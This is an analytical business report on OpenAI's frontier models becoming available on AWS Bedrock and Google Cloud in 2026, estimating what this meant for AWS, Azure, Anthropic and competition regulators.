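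OpenAI's partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, similarly said, "we're seeing our business scale with AWS, with Oracle as well" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*). She also gave no figure. Both statements are probably true, since the product was popular and customers had wanted it for years, but they don't show whether OpenAI accounts for a small or large share of Bedrock.

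### What Amazon reports about Bedrock

In its results for the third quarter, which ended on September 30, Amazon said Fortune 500 companies had spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, while all customers together had used nearly 17 times as many tokens. Both figures cover Bedrock as a whole, and Amazon did not break down either by model developer.

The two growth rates differ partly because they cover different customers, but prices also matter. If the Fortune 500's token use had grown as fast as everyone else's, those companies would be paying about 60 percent less per token than a year earlier. Cheaper models and cached text could easily explain that drop.

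OpenAI's models contributed to the fall. AWS cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, so a customer that immediately doubled its use would still have paid 60 percent less. Token counts can therefore overstate a cheap model's importance to AWS's business.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS history, according to Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. If "multibillion-dollar" means $2 billion a year or more, Bedrock brings in at least 1 percent of AWS's $184 billion in annualized revenue, and the real share could be several times that. Jassy thinks Bedrock could eventually grow as large as EC2, AWS's service for renting out ordinary computing.

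He also said that inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, which suggests that customers are using AI models and not only training them. But AWS customers can also run inference outside Bedrock, so the figure doesn't show Bedrock's size or OpenAI's share of it.

Bedrock's growth could have come from many models. Between its second- and third-quarter results, Amazon added six OpenAI models, including two for cybersecurity, and four new versions of Anthropic's Claude. It also added models from Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. Jassy expects most customers to use several models, often within one application, so a company counted as an OpenAI customer might send only a small share of its requests to OpenAI's models.

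The figures for agents also aren't limited to OpenAI's models. Tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, and they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined, Millward reports. AgentCore works with any model, so many of those agents may not use OpenAI's.

#### Is OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on Bedrock?

OpenAI is probably still well behind, though no public data confirms this. The surveys and usage data on coding tools show which models companies use, but not which cloud they buy them through. Revenue gives a rougher but more useful comparison.

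If half of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came through cloud partners, as it did in 2025, those partners sold about $5.75 billion of Claude. That is not far below OpenAI's total revenue for the quarter, including ChatGPT subscriptions.

If a third of Anthropic's partner sales went through AWS, OpenAI would have needed about 16 percent of its third-quarter revenue to come from Bedrock to match Anthropic's sales there, assuming AWS kept 16 percent of what customers paid. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable result for OpenAI's first full quarter on Bedrock, and a much stronger claim to publish than one about growth.

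### What have customers reported?

Customers' own results could show whether the models are useful even without sales figures. So far, the companies have mostly published praise.

At the December event, OpenAI quoted two customers that had used Daybreak with AWS Continuum to fix flaws in their software. Jacob Brackett, head of platform security at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said the combination helped his team prioritize the most serious flaws and "get patches for those bugs merged fast". Evan McHenry, chief information security officer at the brokerage Robinhood, said Daybreak's independent review improved the fixes Continuum proposed.

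McHenry's statement is slightly more informative because it describes Robinhood's own evaluations. But neither he nor Brackett said how many flaws the tools found, how much faster the fixes were or how many fixes failed. OpenAI published both statements, and Newsroom America repeated them. JPMorgan Chase, the largest company named that day, described what it hopes to do with the cybersecurity models but gave no results.

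Earlier endorsements also lack figures. The drugmaker Amgen praised the models' "compelling advances in capability" in June, according to HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS launch article, but a company could write that after brief testing. Six months is long enough to count how many hours a model saved on one task, so the shortage of figures is a little surprising. Large customers may just dislike publishing their costs.

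OpenAI is also giving eligible organizations up to $25 million in AWS credits for cybersecurity models "to help drive customer adoption" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*). The offer is sensible marketing and small next to AWS's revenue, but tokens bought with free credits are weak evidence of demand. Customers who keep using the models after the credits expire will provide better evidence.

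### How much of AWS's growth came from OpenAI's models?

AWS's revenue grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 37 percent in the second, according to D'Innocenzio. It was the fastest growth in nearly five years and came in the first full quarter after OpenAI's frontier models became generally available. The models may have contributed to the growth, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

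But AWS had already grown 37 percent in a quarter when most customers had access to those models only in the final month. If growth had stayed at 37 percent, AWS would have earned about $760 million less in the third quarter. That difference is the full value of the acceleration, and it reflects sales of everything AWS offers, including OpenAI's models.

The total increase over the previous year was much larger, about $13 billion. Some of that came from OpenAI's own payments to AWS for computing, perhaps as much as $4.5 billion, the quarterly average of its contracts. AWS's revenue would include those payments even if no AWS customer used GPT-6 Astra.

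Anthropic is another large source of revenue for AWS. It made a $100 billion deal with AWS in the first half of 2026, according to *Top 10 AWS News Stories Of 2026 So Far* (Haranas, 2026). If that were spread evenly over ten years, for example, it would bring in $2.5 billion a quarter. AWS also earns money when its customers use Claude on Bedrock.

The table shows estimates of what OpenAI's models might have added. OpenAI earned $10 billion in total in the third quarter, and each row assumes a different share of that came through Bedrock, after AWS kept 16 percent of customers' payments.

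| Share of OpenAI's revenue from Bedrock (assumption) | What customers paid | Share of AWS's $13 billion increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.24 billion | 2% |
| 5% | $0.60 billion | 5% |
| 10% | $1.19 billion | 9% |

The lower rows are plausible only if many customers moved quickly. Large companies often take months to approve a new model, and much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, which AWS didn't start selling until November. A share of a few percent therefore seems more likely than 10 percent.

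Most of AWS's growth would have come from elsewhere even if OpenAI's entire revenue increase had come through Bedrock. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters. Customers would have paid about $3.9 billion for that amount through Bedrock, or 30 percent of AWS's increase. OpenAI's contribution could also be much smaller than the table shows if AWS records only its share of these sales as revenue. In the 10 percent case, AWS would then have added about $190 million instead of $1.19 billion.

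The chip shortage also limits how much a new model can add to AWS's sales. If a hospital's requests to GPT-6 Astra use chips that another customer would have rented anyway, OpenAI's models change who uses AWS more than they increase its sales.

But some of the benefit to AWS would not appear in sales of OpenAI's models. Jassy argues that customers who run AI near their data then buy more storage, networking and ordinary computing from AWS. A company that would have moved its database to Azure to be closer to OpenAI's models may now leave it on AWS, where its spending looks the same as that of a customer who never considered moving.

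## What did the deal change for Microsoft, Anthropic and Google?

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has kept growing quickly since Microsoft lost the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Azure's revenue rose 48 percent in the third quarter of 2026, faster than in the quarter before. Anthropic lost part of the advantage it had from being on every large cloud, but no public figures show that it lost business on Bedrock. Google announced in October that it would also sell OpenAI's models, starting with a test for invited customers. The exclusive ties between cloud companies and AI developers that had worried competition authorities are now looser, but the accompanying investments have grown.

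### Why Microsoft might gain from losing exclusivity

Ben Thompson of Stratechery argued in April that Azure's exclusivity was "actively damaging" Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Companies that wanted AI on the cloud they already used could choose Claude instead, and Anthropic's rapid growth had made the problem urgent.

He also saw some consolation for Azure's managers. Azure no longer has to give OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's models, so its profits should look better.

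The opposite view is that Microsoft gave away Azure's main distinction, a loss that Thompson acknowledged. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, expects that once every cloud has the top models, the winner will be whoever "does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs" (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Azure can compete on all of those, but so can AWS and Google.

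Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is large enough to make Thompson's argument plausible. Even if later funding rounds had diluted it from 27 to 20 percent, it would be worth $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November 2026. A 10 percent change in OpenAI's value would raise or lower the value of that stake by $25 billion, about 75 percent of Azure's quarterly revenue.

OpenAI's valuation rose by about 47 percent between February and November, but that doesn't show that selling through AWS raised it. Anthropic's valuation went from $350 billion to $900 billion in the second quarter alone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). Investors were paying more for leading AI developers generally, and OpenAI's stronger models probably mattered more to them than one new sales channel.

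Azure's exclusivity might not have lasted much longer under the October 2025 terms, which would have ended it once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model meaningfully approximated AGI, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI did not formally declare that it had achieved AGI, and the panel might have rejected such a declaration. But without the April amendment, Microsoft could by now have been arguing with OpenAI over whether its exclusivity and revenue share were about to end.

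### How Azure has grown since April

Azure brought in $33.2 billion between July and September, according to Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Microsoft had never published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars. Azure grew 48 percent, more than the roughly 45 percent Microsoft had forecast in July (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026)).

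| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's growth over a year earlier | 43% | 48% |
| AWS's growth over a year earlier | 37% | 39% |

Microsoft expects Azure to grow by as much as 50 percent in the current quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Azure's lead over AWS in growth widened from about six percentage points to about nine, which suggests that customers did not rush to AWS as soon as it had OpenAI's models.

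Other companies also kept signing contracts with Microsoft. Its backlog of signed but undelivered commercial business rose 8 percent, or about $50 billion, to $678 billion in the second quarter, the first quarter after the exclusivity ended. Chief financial officer Amy Hood attributed the rise to customers other than AI developers, SiliconANGLE reports.

The backlog then stayed almost flat, at $677 billion in September. That was 73 percent higher than a year earlier, but the growth overstates Azure's appeal to ordinary customers, because OpenAI's $250 billion Azure contract, signed in October 2025, could account for most of the roughly $286 billion increase.

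#### Why the growth figure is hard to interpret

Hood said in October that Azure still didn't have enough computing power to meet customer demand. She credited part of the quarter's growth to engineers who got more out of existing chips and freed capacity for Foundry, the Azure service that sells AI models. Prices for high-quality models were also higher than Microsoft had expected, according to 凤凰网.

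If an insurer switches from Azure to Bedrock for GPT-6 Astra, and another company is waiting for the Azure chips it was using, Microsoft's revenue barely changes. Losing exclusivity would noticeably affect Azure's sales only once Microsoft had chips to spare, which may take years. So the 48 percent shows that Azure can fill its data centers without exclusivity, but not how many customers it would have won with exclusivity.

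OpenAI's own spending makes the figure even harder to interpret. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter. The site uses AI to help produce its articles, so the $10 billion figure needs better confirmation. It is possible, since it would be just under half of OpenAI's adjusted costs of $20.9 billion.

If $2 billion of that was OpenAI's revenue share and the rest was for Azure, OpenAI accounted for roughly a quarter of Azure's revenue. The growth of Azure's other business would then depend heavily on what OpenAI had paid a year earlier:

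| OpenAI's Azure spending a year earlier (assumption) | Growth of the rest of Azure |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 30% |
| $5 billion | 45% |

In the first case, most of Azure's customers increased their spending much more slowly than the headline suggests. Deutsche Bank analysts had warned in July of a "concentration risk" from Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI. The April amendment didn't reduce this risk much, because it changed who may sell OpenAI's models but left OpenAI's huge Azure contract in place.

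Microsoft's profit isn't a good guide to the value of its OpenAI stake. The stake added $207 million to net income in the third quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier, but OpenAI was still losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

### What "ship first on Azure" has meant

Microsoft kept the right to get new OpenAI products before other clouds. So far, this has given Azure a lead of between a day or so and several weeks:

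| Model | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, limited access | September 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | By September 22 | By October 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | By October 29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Probably November 18 |

The Azure dates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from Moneypenny (2026), *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*. Brady (2026), *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the September updates. All three models may have reached Bedrock well before October 29, so the actual gaps could be shorter than the table shows. The Bedrock date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a price tracker.

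For GPT-5.6, Azure's lead was probably four days at most.

Azure's lead with GPT-6 Astra was smaller in practice than the release dates imply. Azure got the model on the day OpenAI launched it, but Microsoft said it was only for customers in a Limited Access Program. OpenAI's own launch was also gradual. AWS made the model generally available on Bedrock five days after the launch, so a company outside Microsoft's program could have found it easier to get Astra from AWS, despite Azure's contractual priority.

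In November, Microsoft made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generally available on the day OpenAI released them, and advertised them as "enterprise-ready from day one" (Microsoft (2026)).

It isn't clear how much of AWS's delay comes from the contract. AWS has to load each model into its own accounts, prepare it for its chips and connect it to Bedrock's controls, which could easily take several days. AWS can shorten the delay if this work is the cause, but it can't do much if OpenAI is deliberately holding models back for Azure.

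A delay of a few days makes little difference to a bank that spends two months testing a model before using it, but several weeks could matter more because OpenAI now replaces its models so quickly. Microsoft was promoting GPT-6 Sol for production agents on September 22, and GPT-6.1 Sol was on Azure by the end of that month. A cloud that received models five weeks late could get one after its successor had appeared elsewhere.

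Companies can usually buy a new model directly from OpenAI on launch day, so the head start Azure gets from its ship-first right mainly appeals to those that want to buy through a cloud and can't wait for AWS. Sam Altman also wants OpenAI's cybersecurity models to reach Bedrock on the day they come out, which would eliminate Azure's lead in those models.

Thompson had predicted that OpenAI would focus on AWS, citing the jointly built agent service. OpenAI has put a lot of work into AWS since then, but it has also kept Azure first for major models and made a deal with Google. It seems to be trying to sell everywhere rather than moving from Microsoft to Amazon.

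### Microsoft also sells Claude

Microsoft had begun reducing its dependence on OpenAI before April. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Azure customers also got access to Claude. Microsoft already used Claude alongside OpenAI's models in some Copilot products, and it develops its own models, called MAI.

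Microsoft was already selling models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, when OpenAI's models arrived on AWS. Azure customers who prefer Claude can use it without switching clouds, and AWS customers who prefer GPT can now do the same.

Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion paper gain on its Anthropic stake in the second quarter. If the whole gain came from the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $350 billion to $900 billion, the stake grew from about $2 billion to a little over $5 billion. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth roughly 50 times as much, so it still has far more to gain from OpenAI's success.

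Developing better models of its own could eventually give Microsoft something other clouds can't sell, but while computing capacity is scarce, it also means giving up some current sales. Chief executive Satya Nadella told analysts in July that the chips Microsoft's research teams use to train models are unavailable to Azure's customers.

### What Anthropic lost, and what it got from Amazon

Before April, Anthropic could sell Claude to a company on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure without asking it to change clouds. OpenAI could do this only for companies on Azure. Thompson had been writing for some time that this gave Anthropic a competitive advantage.

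Anthropic lost that advantage on AWS in June, when OpenAI's frontier models became generally available there. It kept the advantage longer on Google Cloud. In late October, Claude was generally available there while OpenAI's models were only in preview, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

Google's customers can also buy a version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself and pay for it through their Google bill. Like ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS Marketplace, this option suits companies that mainly want convenient billing much better than companies that chose a cloud to keep their data away from AI developers.

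#### Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic

Amazon protected its relationship with Anthropic when it began selling OpenAI's models. In April 2026, the month OpenAI's models came to Bedrock, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on AWS.

| | Amazon's new investment | Developer's commitment to AWS | Investment as a share of commitment |
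|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic | Up to $25 billion | Over $100 billion | At most 25% |

For each dollar of computing it sold, Amazon invested more in OpenAI than in Anthropic. That makes sense if it badly wanted OpenAI's business and already had a close relationship with Anthropic, in which it had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024.

Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion with AWS, so it can't easily take its models elsewhere in protest at OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock. But that commitment gives Amazon a strong reason to keep selling Claude, because Anthropic has to earn the money it will spend on AWS.

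#### Has Claude lost share on Bedrock?

There is no public figure for Claude's share of Bedrock before or after OpenAI's arrival. In October, Fried noted that neither Amazon nor OpenAI had said how much additional business the deal had produced. OpenAI's December claim of fast growth on Bedrock doesn't establish that Claude lost anything.

Anthropic's total revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which suggests that its sales on AWS haven't collapsed. About half its revenue came through cloud partners in 2025, so it would have struggled to grow that much while losing a large part of its Bedrock business. If the growth was measured from the second quarter's $11.5 billion, Anthropic added about $5.2 billion, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion, though the companies' different accounting methods exaggerate the gap.

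Claude could have lost share even as its sales rose. If customers spent $90 on Claude and $10 on other models before the deal, then $120 on Claude, $40 on OpenAI's models and $10 on others afterward, Claude's revenue would be up by a third but its share would be down from 90 to about 71 percent. Something like this probably happened on Bedrock, because OpenAI started with no frontier models there and attracted at least some customers, but the size of the shift is unknown.

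Anthropic has also gained ground in agent services. Its Claude Managed Agents entered preview in early December and competes directly, inside AWS, with the agent service that Altman cared most about in April.

### OpenAI's models on Google Cloud

On October 21, 2026, almost six months after the AWS launch, OpenAI announced that its frontier models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud. Google already rented computing capacity to OpenAI but had not sold OpenAI's frontier models to its customers.

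Google Cloud's terms resemble those on AWS. Customers find OpenAI's models in Model Garden, Google's catalog of AI models, and pay through Google Cloud Marketplace. This spending counts toward their existing Google Cloud commitments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026).

Google will also offer the models in two of its own products, the Antigravity development environment and Gemini Agent. This goes further than a catalog listing because developers could use an OpenAI model every day in Google's own coding tool.

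Google invited approved customers to test GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in a limited preview for development and internal use. They could not use the preview in production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Reports that Google has sold OpenAI's models since October therefore overstate what most customers could do.

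OpenAI and Google planned general availability "in the coming weeks". AWS went from limited preview to general availability in 34 days, and at the same pace Google would have launched on November 24. In early December there was still no clear sign of a full launch. Google's testers also got GPT-6 Astra 48 days after the first Azure customers, and OpenAI released the model's successor less than four weeks later.

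#### Why Google would sell a competitor's models

Google has more reason than Amazon to hesitate to offer OpenAI's models, because its own Gemini is one of their main rivals, while Amazon's Nova models are less prominent. Each customer who chooses GPT-6 Astra in Google's Model Garden could have chosen Gemini.

But Google could lose more by refusing to offer OpenAI's models. A retailer that keeps its sales data on Google Cloud and wants an OpenAI model might move the data to AWS or Azure. Leone told Fried he saw the deal as a sign of confidence, since Gemini now has to win customers "with OpenAI sitting right next to it". He didn't think it would necessarily hurt Gemini, because customers still pay Google for its cloud, data services and security whichever model they use.

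Google was also already earning money from a competitor to Gemini, since it sells Claude and has invested in Anthropic. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that a broad choice of models lets customers pick the right one for each job and helps lower their costs. For AWS, Google's deal means that OpenAI's models will do more to keep existing customers than to attract new ones. In June, a company on Google Cloud had a reason to try Bedrock, but that reason may soon disappear.

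### What competition authorities have said

Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union studied the ties between cloud companies and AI developers before OpenAI came to AWS. None blocked a partnership, but they raised concerns that apply equally to the newer deals.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled workers, make it harder for the partnered developer to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive information that its competitors lack. They also noted that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud.

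The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. In 2024, it decided that merger law did not allow it to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic further. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA took into account that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing after the two companies changed their contract that January. Microsoft had therefore already benefited from loosening its exclusivity.

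The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, but it then asked how their exclusivity affected competitors. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should face the stricter rules that the EU's Digital Markets Act sets for "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers.

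#### Does selling on several clouds solve the problem?

The change customers notice most is that a company on AWS, such as an insurer, no longer has to move to Azure to use OpenAI's models through its cloud provider. Because the clouds now differ less in the models they offer, customers can more easily choose one for its price or reliability. Microsoft can no longer use OpenAI's popularity to attract customers who would otherwise prefer AWS.

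But the wider distribution came with more investment. Amazon and Microsoft now each own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. These companies also supply much of the computing that the two developers need, sell the developers' models and offer competing models of their own. The FTC's concern about sensitive information is stronger when one cloud company works closely with two rival developers.

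Shared ownership can also weaken competition. If a Bedrock customer switches from Claude to GPT-6 Astra because it is cheaper, Amazon gains as a shareholder in OpenAI and loses as a shareholder in Anthropic. Amazon would do better on both investments if neither developer cut its prices. Its stake in OpenAI is under 6 percent, so it probably can't dictate prices, but a regulator would reasonably want to know what it can influence.

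OpenAI and Anthropic show little sign so far of competing less. OpenAI cut its prices over the summer, and both companies raised their usage limits for programmers.

Developers without such an investor are probably in greater danger. OpenAI has promised to spend a combined $388 billion with AWS and Azure, and Anthropic has promised to spend over $130 billion with them. Those commitments give the cloud companies a reason to reserve scarce chips for OpenAI and Anthropic. A new developer with a good model might now find several clouds willing to sell it, but be unable to get enough computing power to train the next one.
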